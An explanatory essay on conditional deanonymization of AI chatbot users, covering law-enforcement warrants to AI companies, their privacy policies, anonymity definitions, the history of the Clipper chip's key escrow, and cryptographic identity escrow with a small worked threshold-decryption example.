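# Conditional deanonymization of AI users, from key escrow to know-your-customer rules

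## What conditional deanonymization is and what its parts are

Conditional deanonymization means identifying a user only when a stated condition is met, such as a judge signing a warrant or the user breaking a rule. The user normally appears under an account name, a number or a cryptographic credential, and somebody keeps a record or key that links that label to a real person or organization. The idea is older than AI chatbots. Banks and telephone companies use versions of it, the US government tried one in the 1990s with an encryption chip called Clipper, and cryptographers have studied it under names such as identity escrow and revocable anonymity. Companies that sell access to AI models now face the same problem, because they keep long records of what people type and some users misuse the models.

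A person signs up for a chatbot with an email address created for the purpose, pays by card every month and sends prompts for six months. Nobody at the company knows who the user is or needs to know. Then the police, the company or a victim wants to identify the user.

The police have already done this. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported on a federal search warrant for data about a ChatGPT user. The user was the administrator of dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, and he had described his ChatGPT use, including particular prompts, to an undercover agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency. Investigators therefore knew some of his prompts but not his identity. According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), they asked OpenAI for names and addresses on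 the account, payment data and the user's other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect. The contents of the spreadsheet were not public when Pfefferkorn wrote, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

A company may want a user's name for its own purposes. In 2026, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and asking Grok to sexualize them, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had less information to work with. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes to specific AI laboratories three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through its answers. Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request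 metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen.

Victims have the hardest time learning who a user is. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* concerns a woman who sued xAI after learning that another user of the social network X had asked Grok for a sexualized image of her. Victims like her cannot use the procedure that AI companies offer to the police. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), for example, covers only government agencies and excludes civil litigants, so a victim must get the user's name through a court or persuade the police to request it.

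### What an AI company already holds

According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, transaction history, prompts and uploaded files. The browser or device supplies an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the time of each request, device identifiers and a rough location. Cookies keep some information across visits, even for people who have not logged in. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, listed a phone number among the details the company collected at sign-up. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) explains that, under the policy in force since July 2026, the company may also ask users to confirm their age or identity.

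When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, security and banned accounts. Its consumer policy does not cover content it processes for business customers. For that content, OpenAI may know only the developer whose app the person was using.

Little of this proves who anyone is, because a user can type any name into a form. But most of the items lead to another organization that knows more. The card leads to a bank, which checked its customer's identity. The phone number leads to an operator and the IP address to an internet provider, and each has a record of the subscriber. The made-up email address is the weakest of the items, and may lead only to another phone number. The person in the example is therefore not anonymous to the company, because it holds identifiers that other organizations can match to her name.

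### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

The standard vocabulary comes from *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), which defines each term from the viewpoint of an "attacker". The attacker is whoever is trying to get the hidden information, and may be a court acting lawfully.

A person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick her out from the set of people who might have acted, called the anonymity set. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes an AI system in which an intermediary gathers many users' requests that share a general instruction, adds decoy prompts, shuffles everything and passes it to the model's provider, which cannot tell which user sent which prompt.

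A user's anonymity depends on how the observer's suspicion is distributed as well as on the size of the crowd. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest measuring anonymity across a whole system by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the observer gives to user i. A thousand equally likely users give about 10 bits. If the observer is instead 90% sure of one user and spreads the other 10% evenly over 999 others, the entropy falls to about 1.5 bits. Adding a million more bystanders raises it to about 2.5 bits, but the observer is still 90% sure of the same user.

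A pseudonym is a stable label for a user that does not by itself identify them. Anthropic's 2024 policy gives a clear example, an internal identifier of the form "USER12345". Pfitzmann and Hansen also class a bank account as a pseudonym, one whose holder the bank can look up but the public cannot. A paid chatbot account is the same kind of pseudonym.

Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell when two uses come from the same person. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medical symptom on Monday and for help with a job application on Thursday. If they use one account, the company knows that both prompts came from the same user. If each prompt instead arrives under a new single-use label from a pool of n equally likely users, the company's estimated probability that one person wrote both should stay close to 1/n.

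All of these definitions rest on an assumption, stated by Pfitzmann and Hansen, that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the message itself. This assumption fails for chat prompts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent re-identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, an interview project, with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. Their method extracts identifying details from the text, searches for candidates with similar details and then reasons over the best matches. A condition on identification binds only the people who hold the official record, so anyone else who obtains the text can try this without a warrant.

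### Who someone is and what they said

Schemes differ in what they reveal. The Clipper chip put the keys to encrypted calls in escrow, so it gave access to the content of the calls. Banks keep records of their customers' identities. Lawful interception, in which a telephone operator delivers a named target's communications to an authorized agency, provides both content and identity.

Two warrants show the difference for AI. In the ChatGPT case, investigators had the prompts and wanted to identify the person. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, describes a warrant to xAI in which the FBI knew the suspect and wanted the prompts. Under OpenAI's rules, US agencies can get non-content information about a user with a subpoena, but they need a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and answers. National security law makes a similar distinction.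 According to OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*, the government can use a national security letter to get limited information about a user's identity, but can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request content as well.

With a chatbot, this distinction is hard to maintain in practice because one company holds both kinds of data, and prompts often contain the writer's name, employer or illness. In the ChatGPT case, investigators started from two prompts and requested the user's identity and other conversations in the same warrant.

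### Five parts and four questions

Any conditional deanonymization scheme has five parts, and an ordinary paid chatbot account has them too, even if nobody designed it as a scheme.

| Part | Meaning | In a paid chatbot account |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The step that ties an account, device or credential to a real person or organization | Sign-up with a card or phone number, sometimes an identity check |
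| Custodian | Whoever holds the record or key that connects the account to the person | The AI company, with the bank and phone operator behind it |
| Trigger | The condition that permits or requires identification | A subpoena or warrant, an emergency, a broken rule |
| Opening | The act of using the custodian's record or key to identify a user or read escrowed content | Staff find the account and hand over its data |
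| Oversight of the opening | Whoever approves, limits or learns of the opening | A judge, notice to the user, published counts of requests |

Binding can work without telling the service who the user is. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* on this point. They describe a Chinese state system, which their own organizations helped to create, that ties an AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf) to a verified person without naming that person to any business. Two government agencies share the custodian's role: one knows the person, and the other knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can identify anyone alone, though a state that compels both can.

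Triggers can be looser than they first appear. When a government requests user data, OpenAI commits to disclose it only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. But its privacy policy also lets it share data with authorities, industry peers or other third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic separated flagged conversations from the user's ID before training its safety classifiers on them, but kept the right to "re-identify" them to enforce its rules.

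Oversight depends on who wants to identify the user. For government demands, OpenAI promises to notify the user before disclosure unless the law forbids it or an exception applies, such as an emergency. If a gag order prevents notice, OpenAI promises to notify the user after the order expires. The re-identification clause in Anthropic's 2024 policy doesn't mention a judge or notice to the user.

Four questions apply to every scheme, whatever its technology:

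- Why did people trust it, or refuse to?
- How did insiders, officials or users abuse it or get around it?
- Where did it leak?
- What did it achieve?

A custodian can count its openings, but that count does not show how many crimes they solved, or how many of those the police would have solved anyway.

### Three cryptographic tools

Public-key encryption gives each party two matching keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In *SharedRequest*, users encrypt their private details with the provider's public key, so that the intermediary can pass them on without being able to read them.

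A digital signature uses a key pair in the other direction. The holder signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. In the Chinese system, each agent signs its actions this way. The signature proves that the message was signed with a particular key, but identifying the person behind the key still requires a binding.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a user could prove to an AI company that a bank had checked her passport without giving the company her name or passport number.

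### Arguments for and against

The main argument for these schemes is that they help victims get redress. He et al. contend that, for harms with legal consequences such as fraud, victims have a remedy only if the act can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. Monitoring an anonymous agent does not give victims anyone to sue, and no safeguard prevents every harm. He et al. concede that the trace may lead to a front man rather than the person responsible.

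Deterrence is harder to show. People who know a company can find them may behave better, but the man xAI sued allegedly carried on for more than two months using accounts the company later connected to him. One case cannot show how many other people were deterred.

The argument about repeat offenders is stronger, because banning an account does little to stop a person who can open another. According to TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude*, the campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and new ones replaced those that Anthropic banned. According to Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM*, xAI is asking a court to permanently ban a Grok user himself. Still, a company can keep someone out without knowing their name. It only needs to recognize that a new account belongs to a person it has already banned, which requires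 users to give up some unlinkability but not necessarily to reveal their identity.

The first objection to these schemes is the fear that people will stop asking about sensitive things. Pfefferkorn wonders whether OpenAI would fight a warrant over prompts about protest, abortion or immigration status. Her concern is about future governments, and she does not measure what users already avoid asking. Being named can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported that a federal judge let women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes keep their pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable.

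Breach is the more concrete danger, since stronger binding makes the file on each user more sensitive. *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, published by The Next Web, describes an incident in which roughly 2,500 files of Persona, an identity-checking firm, were accessible on a US government-authorized endpoint. It is unclear how sensitive the files were. A leak of face data is hard to remedy because people can't replace their faces as they would a password. The data can also pass to another company. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy.

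The use of deanonymization can also widen. The ChatGPT warrant sought only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers. But Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find that account could probably also list every account that had typed a given prompt. As a warning, she cites Google, which police began asking for everyone whose phone had been in a certain place at a certain time. Once Google complied, these geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them, and Pfefferkorn asks what technical change would let OpenAI do the same for prompts.

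## The Clipper chip and split custody of keys

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. It was a response to a device AT&T had announced in 1992, which plugged in between the handset and the base of an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES, then the federal encryption standard. Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that police could decrypt, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for a large government order. AT&T then recalled the earlier models.

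Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a custodian holds a copy of a key, or the means to rebuild it, and releases it when a stated condition is met. Besides letting officials decrypt conversations, Clipper let them recognize devices, because each chip sent its serial number with every call.

### How a call worked

Both callers needed a device with the chip. When they pressed a button, the two devices ran a Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which two parties compute the same secret while exchanging only public values. This produced an 80-bit session key used only for that call. Each device then displayed four characters computed from the key, which the callers could read aloud to each other. If the characters matched, nobody was intercepting the call by posing as each caller to the other.

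Each device passed the session key to its Clipper chip, which encrypted the digitized speech with a cipher called Skipjack. The chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who reviewed the system for the government, and Miles Smid, who managed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the contents in September 1994. According to Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, the field held three items:

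| Item | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The session key, encrypted under a key unique to that chip (the unit key) | 80 bits | Lets the holder of the unit key decrypt the call |
| The chip's serial number | 32 bits | Shows which unit key to request |
| A checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect tampering |

The chip then encrypted all three items again under a family key, which was the same in every chip of the family. Writing E with a key's name for encryption under that key, and ‖ for placing items end to end, the field was

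E_family( E_unit(session key) ‖ serial number ‖ checksum ).

An eavesdropper therefore had to get through two layers to reach the session key. The receiving chip did not need to, because its own device had already computed the key. It only checked the field, and it would not decrypt the call until it received one that passed.

### How a wiretap worked

A wiretap began with legal authority to listen to a particular telephone line. The telephone company sent the line's traffic to a government monitoring site. If the agents suspected encryption, they passed the traffic through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board. Two officials called Family Key Agents had to visit beforehand and load the family key, each bringing one half on a disk. The machine could then remove the outer layer of any escrow field and display the serial numbers of both chips.

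An agency with a prepared machine could link a device's calls before asking the custodians of the unit keys for anything. The serial number was a pseudonym that lasted as long as the chip, so the agency could tell that the same device had made two calls, even from different telephone lines if it was tapping both, and could see which other devices it had talked to. The escrow records that Denning and Smid describe matched serial numbers to keys, with no mention of owners' names. The link to a person came from the tapped line, whose subscriber the telephone company knew. Clipper's best-known safeguard, the pair of custodians, therefore protected the content of calls but did not prevent an agency from linking them.

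To decrypt a wiretapped conversation, the agency had to send a certification to both custodians, NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. The certification had to include the agency's name, the wiretap's legal basis and duration, and the serial numbers of the target's chip and the decrypt processor. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was legally authorized. Two officers from each custodian then took disks from a double-locked safe, carried them to the monitoring site, checked the processor's serial number against the certification and loaded their half of the unit key.

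The halves were combined by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two strings of bits differ and 0 where they agree. If one custodian held 0110 and the other 1101, the key would be 1011. A custodian who held only 0110 would learn nothing about the key, because each possible key corresponds to some value of the missing half, and all those values are equally likely. If each custodian had instead held 40 of the key's 80 bits, a dishonest one would have had to try only 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, instead of 2⁸⁰. With exclusive-or, however, losing either half makes the key unrecoverable, so each custodian kept four copies of its disks at two sites. Threshold schemes, which let any k of n holders rebuild a key, avoid this problem.

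With the unit key, the processor could decrypt the session key and then the call. Both directions of a call used the same session key, so the target's unit key could be used to decrypt the other person's speech too. Agents could also decrypt calls they had recorded since the wiretap began. They had to erase the unit key by the time the authorization expired, and the custodians would alert the Justice Department if they did not receive confirmation.

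The split was weaker during manufacture, when one computer briefly held the unit keys and both halves of each. In a secure facility, with officers of both custodians watching, this computer generated the unit keys and their first halves from random values that both custodians had supplied, then computed the second halves from them. A member of the public objected that the chip itself did not truly enforce two-party control. NIST conceded that this had not been one of the chip's design criteria and said it would rely on administrative controls instead.

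### Why people distrusted it

The government adopted Clipper's design as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994 through a NIST notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). NIST reported in the notice that nearly all of the 298 comments from companies and individuals opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected 225 of those comments by email, so the total partly reflects the group's organizing.

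Many commenters objected to the secrecy of the chip's cipher, Skipjack. The government kept it classified so that manufacturers could not build devices with the strong cipher and no escrow, but this also prevented the public from looking for a hidden weakness. The government instead invited outside experts, including Denning, to examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk of a trapdoor. In *Re: Dorothy Denning at it again* (1994), a reply to critics written the week after the government adopted the standard, Denning wrote that the reviewers had not finished examining the key escrow system, though she expected it to protect the keys extremely well.

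As far as anyone has shown, the suspicion about Skipjack itself was unfounded. After the NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, cryptographers soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was only slightly faster than trying every key, but none on the full cipher. People deciding whether to buy a Clipper phone in 1994 could not have known this.

The choice of custodians was a more lasting problem. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so both custodians were in the executive branch. So were the FBI, the first law-enforcement user, and the Justice Department, which sponsored the system, set the rules for releasing keys and audited compliance with them. Courts authorized wiretaps but held no part of any key. Under the rules, the custodians were to release the keys once an agency certified that it had legal authority. Splitting a key between two offices protects well against a thief or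 a corrupt employee in one of them, but a government that directs both can get around it, as in the Chinese agent system. When commenters raised the point, NIST answered that the choice of custodians was a matter for the Attorney General and separate from the technical standard.

It was unclear why a criminal would buy a Clipper phone, since the standard was voluntary and strong encryption software such as PGP was free. NIST answered that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread. Officials also argued that terrorists would have to use them to talk to banks and suppliers. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained documents under freedom-of-information law. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a page from an MIT course, the documents showed that the FBI had privately concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed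 only if the law banned the alternatives, and that it planned to push for a ban. In the 1994 notice, NIST had told worried commenters that the administration would not propose new legislation to limit encryption.

Opposition reached well beyond specialists. CPSR (1994), the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, reported more than 10,000 responses to its petition against Clipper in two weeks, and EPIC later put the total above 50,000. In a Yankelovich Partners poll of 1,000 Americans reported by Time (1994), two-thirds said the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving the ability of police to wiretap, and 80% opposed Clipper after hearing about it. The poll is better evidence than the petition because its respondents had not volunteered, although the 80% figure must depend partly on how the interviewers described the chip.

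In 1994 Blaze showed that the escrow mechanism itself was flawed because its 16-bit checksum was too short to ensure that encrypted traffic carried a genuine escrow field. Denning and Smid replied that the weakness was not practical to exploit in live telephone calls and that production versions of the card Blaze had tested would include a defence. They were also less worried about people who avoided the chip altogether, since those people could use other encryption anyway. In a statement of 2 June 1994, NIST maintained that Clipper had met its basic design objective of secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps. That reply was reasonable for telephones. But Blaze had found the flaw within about a year of the announcement, in a system designed by the country's most experienced codemakers, and critics of later proposals repeatedly cited this.

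### What Clipper achieved

Few people bought devices with the Clipper chip. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, and the Justice Department was the only significant buyer. A government memo from early 1993, collected in EPIC (1993), describes a plan to buy 9,000 AT&T devices at about $1,000 each, and CPSR cited a forecast of 70,000 Clipper purchases, but neither number measures actual sales.

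NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to establish and $16 million a year to operate. With 9,000 devices, the operating cost alone comes to nearly $1,800 per device each year, more than the device itself cost. With 70,000 devices, it would still have been about $230. The benefit is less clear, since the custodians had not released any operational keys by mid-1994.

Clipper had failed as a product by 1996. The government tried again with systems it called key recovery, in which private companies could hold the keys, and offered easier export licences to firms that adopted them. At the time, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a special licence to sell it abroad. The government gave this up in 2000 under pressure from industry and some allies, and relaxed the export rules. The Clipper standard formally stayed in force until 19 October 2015,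 according to NIST's catalogue entry for the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

Blaze doubts that a better checksum would have saved the scheme. The database of keys would have been an attractive target, and Clipper required special hardware at a time when software was making encryption almost free.

### The argument against exceptional access

After Clipper, the dispute shifted from one chip to any system that guarantees governments a way to read encrypted data, which people in the field call exceptional access. Eleven cryptographers and security researchers made the technical case against it in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which considered key recovery in general. After British and American leaders renewed the demand for access, the same eleven and four others returned to the question in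 *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The second report is therefore an update by the same critics, not independent confirmation of the first.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) starts from the access police ask for, which must be secret from the user, available at any hour and fast, within two hours under the US rules of 1997. Someone must therefore keep a very sensitive key, or a set of them, safe for years and also ready for use at short notice. The paper argues that splitting keys, choosing private custodians or changing the encryption method does not remove this conflict.

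Small changes to a cryptographic system often introduce fatal flaws, and exceptional access is a large change. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues counted more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. For each request, a custodian would have to quickly authenticate the officer, check the court order, confirm the target and dates, recover the right key, send it securely and keep a record. By 2015 the system would also have had to cover hundreds of thousands of software developers around the world. Secrecy makes exceptional access features harder to test. When the NSA examined telephone switches built for government wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted.

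Denning and Smid had defended Clipper with a long list of safeguards. No one person could program chips, hold key halves and also decrypt calls. Opening a safe took two people, officers sealed disks in numbered tamper-evident packages, and the system logged every release. But Denning and Smid acknowledged that they had not assessed how well these safeguards would work. The safeguards also do not carry over easily to a larger system. Many of them depended on people carrying disks by hand, and the planned final version would have sent the keys electronically to meet its two-hour target.

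Law enforcement officials have tended to respond that building access in early is safer than adding it late. In 1995 Denning called it "a much safer bet to put it into the system", with laws and procedural checks on its use, according to Elon University's collection of early internet predictions. Two decades later James Comey, then director of the FBI, similarly argued that companies should deal with security risks at the design stage and not improvise when investigators arrive with a court order. This is sound engineering advice if access is going to exist, but it does not show that the risk can be made small enough.

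A custodian's database puts the keys to many people's secrets in one place, where a thief or a bribed employee can reach them. Clipper split each key between custodians so that stealing one custodian's disks would gain a thief nothing, but the decrypt processor still combined the parts into the whole unit key. The 1997 report estimated that splitting a key at least doubles the cost of the custodians, and Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that demands for rapid access would make splitting or offline storage impractical. Intruders have used systems built for lawful access. Between 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretap functions in a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, and the hackers known as Salt Typhoon later reached wiretap systems at American telephone companies.

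In a statement circulated as *Dorothy Denning attacks Leahy's crypto bill* (1996), which opposed a proposal to loosen controls on encryption, Denning also argued that businesses were moving toward key escrow to protect their own information. Abelson and colleagues partly agree, since a company does need a spare key to a departed employee's files, and many companies keep one. But government access also requires recovering the keys to phone calls, and doing so in secret. A company almost never needs the key to a finished call, since the callers can agree on a new one, and it has no reason to hide the recovery from its own staff.

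Clipper lacked forward secrecy, the property that stealing a key today does not expose past conversations. Modern systems achieve it by using a new key for each session and destroying it afterwards. Clipper also used a new session key for each call, but it sent a copy of that key down the line, encrypted under a unit key that never changed. Anyone who had recorded the calls and later obtained both the unit key and the family key could read all of them. One industry commenter complained to NIST about this, and NIST replied that later chips could add technical limits. Denning's safeguards required agents to erase the unit key when the wiretap ended, which would constrain an agency that followed the rules but would not protect against a stolen copy.

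The 2015 paper describes a problem with systems that use one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, as many now do. A third party given that key could forge messages as well as read them. Using separate keys, as in the 1990s, would avoid this, but it would double the computing work and create more opportunities for mistakes.

Clipper's key custodians were American, and it was never clear why a French or German company should buy a phone that the US government could open. The problem is worse for a messaging service with users everywhere. If Britain can require access, so can China, and a British developer with Chinese customers would have to decide whether to comply. Criminals could use software from a country that makes no such demand. In 2015 David Cameron, then British prime minister, argued that the state should be able to read any form of communication with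 a warrant signed by the home secretary, but he did not say which states should have that power over the same service. I know of no proponent who has solved this problem by technical means, and a treaty would probably help more than a better cipher.

These premises make a strong case that exceptional access adds risk, but they do not show that the risk outweighs the benefit of the crimes it might help solve. Abelson and colleagues concede that there is a case for giving the police the best tools available, and they do not estimate how many investigations encryption defeats. They note that the FBI warned in 1992 that within three years no more than 40% of its wiretaps might be intelligible, which did not happen. Blaze reports that of 3,194 wiretaps in the latest report available in 2011, investigators met encryption in six and got the evidence in all six. He explains that investigators adapted,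 since the readable text or the keys usually exist somewhere on a computer they can reach. Those numbers leave out locked phones and wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected encryption. They also predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps.

### Apple and the European Union

The legislation that the British government was promising in 2015 became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to provide data. In February 2025 The Washington Post revealed that the government had used the Act against Apple. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups and other files with keys that Apple does not hold, and it reportedly covered users worldwide. Instead of building the access, Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain, which left new British users with less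 protection from both hackers and the police.

The American government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had issued a new order, this time limited to British users' data. Critics had predicted that cross-border demands would lead to this kind of dispute, in which one government seeks access to the data of people whom another government considers its own to protect. The dispute did not test their predictions about complexity or stolen keys, because Apple never built the system.

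The European Commission has moved more cautiously. In its June 2025 roadmap on police access to data, it promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, meant to identify and assess ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Abelson and colleagues had asked in 2015 that anyone who wants such access first publish concrete technical requirements, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. The Commission's 2025 roadmap did not propose a design that anyone could test.

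## Cryptographic identity escrow

Clipper put the keys for decrypting telephone calls in escrow. Identity escrow applies the same idea to names. A user proves that she is entitled to use a service without telling it who she is, and gives it an encrypted copy of her identity that only a designated authority can decrypt. In *Identity Escrow* (1998), Kilian and Petrank illustrate this with a parking garage. An automatic gate must check that each driver has a permit, but the owner normally doesn't need drivers' names. If someone commits a murder in the garage, however, the owner and the police have good reason to find out who was there that night. They can't learn this from the gate if all drivers use the same code, but recording names at the gate would mean tracking every driver all year.

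Kilian and Petrank argued that escrowing names should work better than escrowing keys. Two people on an encrypted call gain nothing from key escrow, so they will avoid it if they can, and Clipper's poor sales support this. A parking garage that escrows drivers' names does gain something, and it can turn away any driver who does not comply. They also argued that identity escrow can improve privacy, since many services otherwise demand a name from everyone at the start. Whether it does depends on what the scheme replaces, and drivers who now pay with coins would lose privacy.

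### Members, issuers and openers

Most of the cryptographic techniques for identity escrow come from group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf. Anyone can check the signature with the group's single public key, but only the group manager can identify the signer. To get through a gate, a member signs a random message that the gate has just chosen. The message includes the time and the gate's name, so that nobody can reuse the signature later or somewhere else.

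The group manager in this arrangement both admits members and unmasks them. Kilian and Petrank gave these jobs to different parties. An issuer checks a person's identity and gives her a certificate, which is the binding. An escrow agent, or opener, is the custodian of the key that reveals names. The service she wants to use can check proofs but can't admit members or unmask them.

The opener is needed only when someone requests a name, so Kilian and Petrank suggest keeping its key in secure hardware inside a bank vault, where attackers have fewer chances to reach it. Clipper's custodians, by contrast, had to take part in making the chips. A corrupt opener would also need help from the service, which holds the encrypted names, to identify anyone, whereas an agency could collect Clipper's encrypted keys by tapping a line.

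The most efficient version, which Kilian and Petrank built on a group signature scheme by Camenisch and Stadler, did not fully separate the opener from the issuer. The opener recovers a number and has to ask the issuer whose it is. If the issuer has closed or refuses to help, nobody can name the user, though Kilian and Petrank point out that some people would want this extra protection. A second version separated the two completely, but it was slower and let the issuer impersonate members. Kilian and Petrank told readers to imagine the words "Well, it sure looks to us that..." before every security claim.

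### The construction in steps

Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003), replaced such claims with definitions and a proof. Their construction follows the same outline as earlier, faster schemes. With one change, that the member makes her own keys, it goes like this:

1. The member creates a pair of signing keys. The issuer checks who she is and signs a certificate that ties her public key to her place on the membership list, say number i.
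2. The service sends her a random message and she signs it with her private key. She does not show the service this signature, because it would match her public key and identify her.
3. She encrypts i, her public key, the certificate and the signature to the opener's public key, mixing in a new random number r.
4. She sends the service the ciphertext with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains a valid certificate from the issuer and a valid signature by the certified key.
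5. If the trigger occurs, the service passes the ciphertext to the opener, who decrypts it and reads i.
6. The opener publishes the decrypted contents and r. Anyone can repeat the encryption and check that it produces the same ciphertext.

The proof in step 4 stops a user from encrypting an invalid identity or someone else's. Because r changes each time, two visits by the same member look unrelated. This protects the member's privacy, but the service then needs an opening just to enforce a ban, unless the scheme adds another way to recognize a banned member who returns.

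### A two-of-three opening in small numbers

Anyone who holds the whole opening key can identify every user, so many schemes split the key among several holders. In the following example, three holders each have a share, and any two of them can open a ciphertext together. The example uses ElGamal encryption, as Kilian and Petrank did in one of their schemes.

All multiplication is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 4 then run through eleven values and start again:

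| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 4, modulo 23 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

Since the powers repeat after eleven steps, arithmetic on exponents is modulo 11. The secret opening key is 7, so the public key is 4⁷ = 8.

A dealer splits the secret, 7, by choosing the line f(z) = 7 + 3z mod 11, which equals the secret at z = 0. Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10, holder 2 gets f(2) = 2 and holder 3 gets f(3) = 5. Any two holders can find f(0), because two points determine a line. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through that holder's point.

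A user whose identity is the number 13 picks r = 5 and computes two values modulo 23. The first is 4⁵ ≡ 12. The second is her identity multiplied by a mask, 13 × 8⁵ ≡ 13 × 16 = 208 ≡ 1. Her ciphertext is (12, 1).

To open it, holders 1 and 2 each raise the first value to the power of their share:

- Holder 1 computes 12¹⁰ = 2.
- Holder 2 computes 12² = 6.

They combine these results with weights 2 and −1, which recover the secret from the two shares, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18 and 18 mod 11 = 7. Using the weights as exponents gives 2² × 6⁻¹. The inverse of 6 is 4, because 6 × 4 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so the mask is 4 × 4 = 16. Dividing the second value, 1, by 16 gives 13, because 16 × 13 = 208 also leaves a remainder of 1.

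Neither holder revealed a share, and nobody reconstructed the secret 7 during the opening. Clipper's decrypt processor, in contrast, combined the two custodians' halves into the full unit key. The dealer in this example knew the secret, but the holders can do without a dealer by generating the key jointly.

A dishonest holder could still make the opening fail or identify the wrong person. If holder 1 sends 3 instead of 2, the calculation produces identity 16, which may belong to an innocent member. To prevent this, each holder publishes, at the start, 4 raised to the power of their share, which is 6 for holder 1. Holder 1 then proves in zero knowledge that the same exponent turns 4 into 6 and 12 into 2. A holder who sent 3 could not produce this proof.

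Anyone could break this example by trying eleven exponents. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves, so that finding the secret from the public key is infeasible.

### Anonymity, traceability and framing

Before 2003, papers on group signatures listed many requirements with overlapping names and imprecise meanings. Bellare and colleagues reduced them to two and defined each as a game against an attacker.

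In the game for full anonymity, the attacker receives the secret signing keys of every member. It chooses two members and a message, receives a signature by one of them, and has to guess which one signed. It may also ask the manager to open any other signature. The scheme passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random guessing. Because the attacker has every signing key, a scheme that passes keeps a member's past signatures anonymous even if someone later steals her key.

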